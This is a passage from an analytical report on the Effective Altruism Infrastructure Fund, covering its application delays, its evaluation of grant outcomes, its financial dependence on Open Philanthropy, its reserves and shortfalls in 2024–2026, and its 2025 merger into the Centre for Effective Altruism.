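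The main cause was a shortage of staff. EAIF had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023, but by the end of the year it had only Barnes, who worked part-time, and Parikh, the acting chair. Barnes thought it unlikely that the fund had used more than about a quarter of one full-time post over the previous three months, or about ten hours a week. Applications averaged 28 a month between June 2023 and March 2024, so they would have had roughly an hour and a half for each, including emails, votes and legal questions.

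CEARCH, a research group, called the waits unreasonable in its *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* and thought hiring more grantmakers would be fairly easy. Zhang replied for EA Funds that most other funders were as slow or slower, and that a bad hire could do a lot of damage. He also denied the report's claim that CEA had needed to step in to help assess EAIF's grants, and CEARCH then offered to remove it.

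CEARCH replied that the fund should meet its own timetable, which was to answer most applicants within three weeks and all within two months. People use such dates to decide when to leave a job or look elsewhere for money. This seems right, and the therapist's case supports it, since a realistic date would have prevented much of the harm even if the decision had come no sooner. CEARCH also noted that it might need EAIF's money itself, so it had some reason to hold back criticism.

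Most applicants did not wait that long. The median response time between June 2023 and March 2024 was 27 days, but the average was 42 because a minority waited far longer. Parikh had earlier reported average response times across EA Funds of 14 days for people who had applied in the previous 30 days and 25 days for those who had applied in the previous 90. A commenter objected that such averages exclude the longest waits, since nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited more than 30, and suggested publishing the waits at several percentiles for applications at least three months old.

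Staffing recovered somewhat in 2024. Harri Besceli worked on the fund for about 20 hours a week, and three other managers worked about five hours each. Besceli also redesigned parts of the process to meet deadlines. Jamie Harris then said turnaround times were much better, typically six weeks or less. That is hard to compare with a 27-day median, but it would be an improvement for applicants with the longest waits.

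After the payment pause of 2025, EA Funds used its *Evaluation Process Update* to ask individual applicants to allow extra time. Watine (2026) acknowledged in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants to the funds had still waited too long.

### Do the grants work?

EAIF asks grantees to fill in a short form about their results after six months. Managers use these forms, and a grantee's record, when somebody applies for a second grant. People whose projects failed are presumably less likely to apply again, so looking only at renewals would make the fund's results seem better than they are. Barnes said in January 2024 that the fund had no process for reviewing its grants as a whole, which he called a problem he would like to fix. Aird used to write down forecasts for most of the grants he recommended so he could check them later, but he believed most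 of his colleagues did not have time to do this.

The June 2023 report does include a few outcomes. One person received $15,500 to move from a doctorate into a biosecurity career, tried out for several jobs, and decided to go back and finish the doctorate. The grantee had spent $10,000 and planned to return the rest. The result was modest for a grant that every reference had strongly supported, though it may have saved the person from a bad career move.

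In another case, the managers revised their own estimate. They gave $21,800 to The Life You Can Save, a group that raises money for charities, to print and give away about 4,000 books in Australia. The group had moved about $23 million to charities in 2021 on a budget of $1.3 million. The managers used this record to predict that the books would bring in about $350,000, or nearly $90 per book. The prediction assumes that extra books would raise money as efficiently as everything else the group did. Some managers later decided that they had overestimated how much of the money was given because of the group. They had no new evidence, and they still thought the grant was worth making.

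Barnes has made the stronger claim that the average EAIF grant probably does more good than a typical GiveWell grant. In his example, a $1,000 EAIF grant leads one person who earns $50,000 a year to give 1% of that income to GiveWell's top charities for ten years. Those charities receive $5,000, five times the size of the grant. Barnes added that many grantees do more than raise money for global health, and that he sees even better opportunities in animal welfare and the long-term future.

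He called this a personal view that depended on many assumptions, and said that such multipliers often need a large discount. In his example, the grant breaks even if one project in five finds such a donor and the others find nobody. Barnes was also describing an average, which a few very successful grants can pull up even if most do worse than GiveWell's. When a questioner asked what share of grants were "wins", he gave no figure because the fund did not sort its grants that way.

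In late 2024, EAIF granted Rethink Wellbeing $50,000 for a mental health programme for about 175 people in the movement, or $286 a person. According to the grant's description on the fund's page, the programme would bring gains in well-being and productivity worth about 30 full-time work-years a year, or about two months of extra work per participant. If the estimate is correct, EAIF paid less than $1,700 for each work-year. That is a very low price, so the grant could be worthwhile even if the estimate is exaggerated.

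If the true effect were a tenth of that, the programme would still produce three work-years, at about $17,000 each. At the €50 an hour that the managers used for the Amsterdam office, these would be worth several times the grant. But each participant would gain only four or five working days, and the programme takes up some of their time. If it took up a working week, it would cancel the productivity gain, and improved well-being would be the only remaining reason for the grant.

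The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few months later without it, so a before-and-after survey would overstate the effect. Comparing participants with similar people who had not yet taken part would give much better evidence. The fund's page lists the grant under "outstanding outcomes" but describes only its purpose and expected gains.

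CEARCH made a similar complaint about the fund as a whole. It wanted to see results, such as money that a grantee had moved to good charities, and argued that payouts are a cost, not a measure of success. Zhang accepted that the lack of clear measures was a fair criticism, though he thought EA Funds explained its decisions more fully than any other EA funder he knew of. When a reader of *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) asked about evaluations, the reply was that they should probably go in the fund's next post. Another reader, who lived in London, was surprised that EAIF had paid for a year of Newspeak House as an EA community hub, because they had never had the impression that it was trying to be one. A visit or a few phone calls could have settled that question, and a retrospective evaluation would include that kind of check.

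EAIF commissioned an evaluation of its past grants. In 2024 Besceli announced that Alex Barry was working with the fund to find out how valuable the grants had been, what had come of them, and what the fund should do differently. Barry probably had earlier ties to EAIF, since someone of that name received $11,066 from it in 2021, partly to develop funding opportunities for it. The fund planned to publish a version of the evaluation, but there is no sign that it has, and Barry's findings are not known.

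## Where the money comes from and how independent the fund is

A fund can depend on others for its money, its staff or its judgement. These often go together, but a fund can depend on others for one without the rest. For example, EAIF could get all its money from one rich donor and still fund projects that the donor would reject. For most of the fund's history, people worried about Open Philanthropy's influence. Since the July 2025 merger, they have also had reason to worry about CEA's.

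### Open Philanthropy's money and staff

In spring 2021 EAIF had $1.8 million and could expect about $1.4 million more from donors by November, according to *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more funding*. Open Philanthropy gave the fund $500,000 that year after an investigation by its grantmaker Claire Zabel, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. The grant was useful but did not make up most of the fund's budget.

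Parikh and Zhang disclosed that Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80% of EAIF's funding in 2022. If that share applies to the roughly $11.3 million in grants that EAIF recommended that year, other donors paid for at most $2.3 million.

| Date | What Open Philanthropy paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EAIF | $500,000 |
| February 2022 | Grants by EAIF and the LTFF, over two years | $7,783,000 |
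| After February 2022 | Grants by EAIF alone | $4,929,000 |
| February 2023 | Grants by both funds, and $150,000 for operating costs | $3,150,000 |
| May 2023 | Grants by both funds, and operating costs | $3,370,000 |
| December 2023 | Grants by both funds, and operating costs | $5,026,513 |
| 2025 | Operating costs of EA Funds | $602,000 |

These sums come to about $25.4 million. Only $5.4 million of that was for EAIF alone, including the $4,929,000 that Good Ventures lists. The split between EAIF and the LTFF is not public for the joint grants, such as the large one in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022). Good Ventures gives the operating share for February 2023, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) gives only a total for May.

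Institutions had historically provided less than half of the LTFF's money, but its chair, Asya Bergal, joined Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2021, two months after becoming chair. EAIF's chair, Daniel, joined only in November 2022, ten months into the year when EAIF got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

According to EA Funds, Zabel supervised both chairs in their jobs at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds. She also met Parikh regularly to advise on strategy and day-to-day problems. None of this shows that she steered individual grants. But by early 2023, an EAIF manager who disagreed with Open Philanthropy was disagreeing with the fund's main donor and the chair's employer, which also had an employee on the board.

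Influence on EAIF's judgement is harder to document, but its deference on university groups and its use of Open Philanthropy's funding bar are fairly clear examples.

### The separation of August 2023

Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation. They and Parikh had become keener on an independent EA Funds after the FTX Future Fund's closure left Open Philanthropy more dominant. The Future Fund was a large funder that got its money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

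In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Bergal and Daniel would step down as chairs, and that Parikh would meet with a board member from outside Open Philanthropy rather than with Zabel. Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to EAIF or the LTFF over the next six months. It would give each fund up to $3.5 million, so a fund would need $1.75 million from other donors to receive the full amount.

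EAIF wanted to grant $800,000 a month but expected only $67,000 a month in donations, or about $200,000 with the match. The table shows these figures over six months alongside the actual results.

| EAIF over six months | Donations | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in August 2023 | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Enough for every grant it wanted to make | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.8 million |
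| Most that the match allowed | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | $5.25 million |
| Actual, matched donations only | about $1 million | about $2 million | about $3 million |

*Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* gives the final figures and also counts about $200,000 in donations that Open Philanthropy did not match. Donors therefore gave EAIF at least two and a half times what it had expected, but EAIF still left about $1.5 million of the match unclaimed.

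EAIF raised much of the money early, with about $500,000 in cash and firm promises by 13 September (Linch and calebp, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, 2023). With the match, that was worth $250,000 a month, which still left a gap of $550,000. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) attributes the gap partly to the changed relationship with Open Philanthropy. Donations then slowed. By 21 December the LTFF had filled its match, but EAIF had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists a December grant of $5,026,513. This is close to the two funds' total claims of $4.8 million, so most of it was probably match money.

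Zabel wrote in the announcement that Open Philanthropy wanted to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the funds and liked them, and that donors should not read the match as a strong endorsement by Open Philanthropy itself. She described a balance between guarding against Open Philanthropy's blind spots and saving its money for the projects it thought best. Her account also allows a less flattering explanation, that Open Philanthropy had come to prefer some of its other options.

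She also said that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants. Someone who gave EAIF $1,000 therefore also moved $2,000 there from Open Philanthropy's other longtermist work. The match gave donors an extra reason to give only if they thought EAIF would use that money better.

The terms also limited the independence they were meant to encourage. Open Philanthropy would match donations only while the funds operated much as before. During the match, EAIF published its plan to focus on principles-first EA, but it scheduled the pilot for the second quarter of 2024, after the match closed. There is no evidence that the condition influenced this timing. Open Philanthropy also refused to match very large funders, such as any that gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, because Zabel thought matching them might make the funds more dependent on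 existing major donors.

### The case for separation

The argument for separation is that when one funder dominates a field, a project it wrongly rejects has few other sources of money, and that a fund with its own money and staff will judge some of these projects differently. The argument also depends on other donors replacing enough of the dominant funder's money, if it steps back, for the fund's different judgement to matter.

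Events in 2025 support the worry about dominance. The anonymous organisation that got $393,510 was one of several that turned to EAIF as Open Philanthropy withdrew from some areas. But EAIF noted that most of them had at least one other source of money. Open Philanthropy may also have been right to withdraw, in which case EAIF was keeping weaker projects alive. The benefit of a second funder depends on whether EAIF's managers know or notice something that Open Philanthropy's do not.

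That makes the claim about separate judgement the most important part of the argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. A reader of the 2023 announcement asked how EA Funds would ensure that separation brought in more perspectives. Parikh replied that EA Funds had no explicit plans for this. He expected to make some decisions differently from Open Philanthropy, but mainly wanted to find the grants that each fund judged most cost-effective. When hiring, he would consider people's worldviews but look mostly for grantmaking skill and sound reasoning. The reader pointed out that "Increase the diversity of perspectives" came first on the announcement's list of possible benefits. Parikh accepted the criticism, deleted the line about having no plans and promised a fuller answer.

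EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but added that this was not a strong commitment. It did not rule out Open Philanthropy employees serving as ordinary fund managers.

EAIF did change direction within months, when Parikh proposed the principles-first plan. The plan was partly a division of labour with Open Philanthropy, though, so the managers were still planning around the larger funder. That may be sensible for a small fund, but it is not the same as catching the larger funder's mistakes.

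Independence from Open Philanthropy also does little to prevent favouritism within the movement. In a comment on the announcement, a long-standing donor wrote that they thought of EAIF and the LTFF as "a slush fund for OPP/EVF to dole out to their friends", meaning Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures. The donor hoped that separation would change this impression. They later added that the impression might be out of date, or unfair to the LTFF, but that they had often cringed at EAIF's grants, thinking of what the money could have done for animals or global health.

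When asked for examples, the donor named paid organisers of student groups. They argued that most college clubs manage with volunteers, and that students may think a club about effective giving is self-serving if they learn that its organiser is paid. This argument is more about value for money than favouritism. Another commenter thought most student organisers were too young and unknown for favouritism to explain their grants. Someone replying for the fund said that EAIF no longer supported university groups. They acknowledged some harm to the movement's reputation but thought it was small, and said that groups with paid organisers tended to show more measurable results. They also said that stronger groups may be more likely to get paid organisers.

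EAIF has close ties to some of its grantees. Three of the grants in the March 2024 report, totaling $192,000, went to Rethink Priorities, where Linch Zhang, the report's main author, worked when EAIF approved them. He took no part in the decisions, and the report discloses the connection. That is about as much as donors can expect when funders and grantees come from the same small community, but they still have to trust the colleagues who made the decisions.

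### From surplus to shortage, 2024–2026

For a while EAIF needed much less money than it had expected, so the claim that other donors would step in was tested in unusual conditions. In August 2023 EA Funds was confident that EAIF could spend $800,000 a month on projects above its funding bar. In the nine and a half months to March 2024, EAIF granted about $146,000 a month, and that May it had about $2.3 million in reserve.

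Staffing probably explains much of this. Parikh had expected the chairs to be hard to replace, and a reader had asked whether EA Funds should find successors before the chairs left. Instead, EAIF spent the winter with two part-time people, who could not have assessed close to $800,000 of grants a month. Separation had brought in money from new donors but reduced the fund's capacity to spend it.

The reserve had reached $3.3 million by November 2024, and Besceli told donors in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) that EAIF had no significant need for more money. He expected the fund to grant about $2.5 million in 2025, with an 80% chance that the total would be between $1 million and $4 million. The managers planned to look for good projects instead of waiting for applications, and to consider larger organisations again.

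One commenter found it strange that EA Poland was short of money while the fund for EA infrastructure was not. Besceli answered that EAIF often turned down projects he thought did some good, because he did not think they could compete with work outside EA infrastructure, such as projects the other EA Funds might support. He added that EAIF would save any surplus for later grants rather than pass it to other causes. Some donors may not like this independent judgement, because they chose to fund infrastructure and the managers may keep their money in reserve if they are not convinced by the projects on offer.

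By May 2025 the fund could no longer pay for everything it wanted to support, though its managers raised their bar for grants only slightly. The shortage came partly from the organisations that Open Philanthropy had left and partly from the success of the fund's own search for projects. After less than a week of full-time work on outreach, EAIF had, among other things, granted $280,265 to Ark Philanthropy, a new organisation that advises very rich donors. That grant and the $393,510 one came to about $674,000, more than a quarter of what Besceli had expected to spend in the whole year.

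In November 2025 Besceli put the balance at $1.3 million. After another $0.4 million of grants, EAIF would start 2026 with about $0.9 million, which would last less than four months at the 2025 rate of grantmaking. To match 2025's $2.8 million of grants, it would have to raise $1.9 million.

That would be difficult, because EAIF would need nearly three times what donors had given over the previous twelve months. In that time its balance had fallen by $2 million while it granted about $2.7 million, so donors must have given roughly $0.7 million. Donations were low partly because EAIF had spent five months telling donors that it did not need their money, including in December, when many people give. The reserve had grown by $1 million between May and November 2024, after the match ended, so donors were probably willing to give more than $0.7 million a year if asked.

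EA Funds has not published a 2026 balance for EAIF. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum* (2026), CEA had not set firm fundraising targets by February, and its leaders thought its provisional aim of 10–15% growth was too modest. Applied to EAIF's $0.7 million, that growth rate would bring in only about $0.8 million. In April, Watine of EA Funds admitted that the funds had done too little fundraising.

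Open Philanthropy kept paying for the staff and systems behind the grants. In 2022 it covered all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 for the four funds. When it ended its fixed grants in 2023, Parikh did not know who would pay next. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another $602,000, mostly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. According to EA Funds, Open Philanthropy no longer paid for any of the grants themselves. This gives Open Philanthropy much less influence over what EAIF funds, but EAIF would still have trouble paying its grantees if the operating money stopped.

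### Inside CEA again

EA Funds left the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2020 so that each could concentrate on a narrower job. They decided to reunite in 2025 because Effective Ventures, which housed both, was winding down. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gives largely practical reasons. EA Funds moved more than $10 million a year across several countries and legal systems, with two full-time employees and little expertise in operations. CEA was already building finance and legal teams, and it could advertise the funds at its events and on its websites. Parikh and CEA's leaders thought EA Funds was more likely to survive within CEA than alone. The merger went ahead while both were still inside Effective Ventures. In February 2026, CEA was aiming to leave Effective Ventures by the middle of the year.

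Effective Ventures and CEA stopped processing new grants for June and July. EA Funds would not process any application that arrived after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who applied on 10 May faced a wait of about twelve weeks before the usual process began.

The merger terms protect donors' money better than the fund's judgement. CEA must spend donations to each fund on that fund's grants, not on another fund or its own projects. EA Funds also promised not to pay CEA's operating costs. This is stricter than the old practice, under which EAIF gave CEA both general funding and money for particular programmes, according to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*.

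But an EAIF manager can favour CEA without giving it money, by turning down a rival. If somebody applied for a grant to start a conference series or discussion site that would compete with CEA's, CEA employees would now both assess the application and carry out the legal and financial checks. Parikh and CEA's leaders admitted that the merger could make it harder for competitors to get money, and that they could not entirely remove a bias towards CEA's interests. They answered that the common goal was a better world, not the protection of CEA's programmes, and that they would welcome criticism and new funders.

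This is honest, but good intentions are a weak safeguard against a bias people may not notice in themselves. Letting someone outside CEA decide on applications from its competitors would be a stronger safeguard. New funders would also help, but the merger removed an independent funder. If EA Funds published a list of grants with reasons, donors could also check whether EAIF funds work that CEA would not, as Watine wants.

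### Community Building Grants

CEA's Community Building Grants, which began in 2018 for city and national groups, show what the merger changes in practice. In May 2021 CEA narrowed the programme to the places it thought most promising, and EAIF began to assess some of the groups left out. In *CEA’s Community Building Grants are becoming more targeted*, a CEA staff member said that CEA was not covering every worthwhile opportunity and encouraged other organisers to try EAIF. An organiser whom CEA did not fund could then apply to a separate committee with a different view of what a group was for.

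That is changing now that EA Funds is taking over these grants, which the future head of EAIF will also run. The Centre for Effective Altruism said in March 2026 that most of the programme's value came from the money, so it phased out or handed over the retreats, regular calls and other support that came with the grants. It acknowledged that organisers would have less contact with the people deciding on their grants, and that good ideas might go unfunded as a result.

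Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has funded the Community Building Grants, and CEA will not count that money as part of what EAIF raises. EAIF's own grants therefore still do not depend on Coefficient Giving. But whoever runs EAIF will also be spending Coefficient Giving's money, which brings back some of the overlap that the 2023 separation removed.

It also means that a group which loses its Community Building Grant and turns to EAIF will find the same person in charge. New groups cannot apply to the programme, which the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* still described as closed to them in September 2026. They can ask CEA for help with running expenses, but they have to apply to EAIF for an organiser's salary. A promising new group must therefore compete for EAIF's much scarcer donations, while established groups draw on money from the largest funder in the field.
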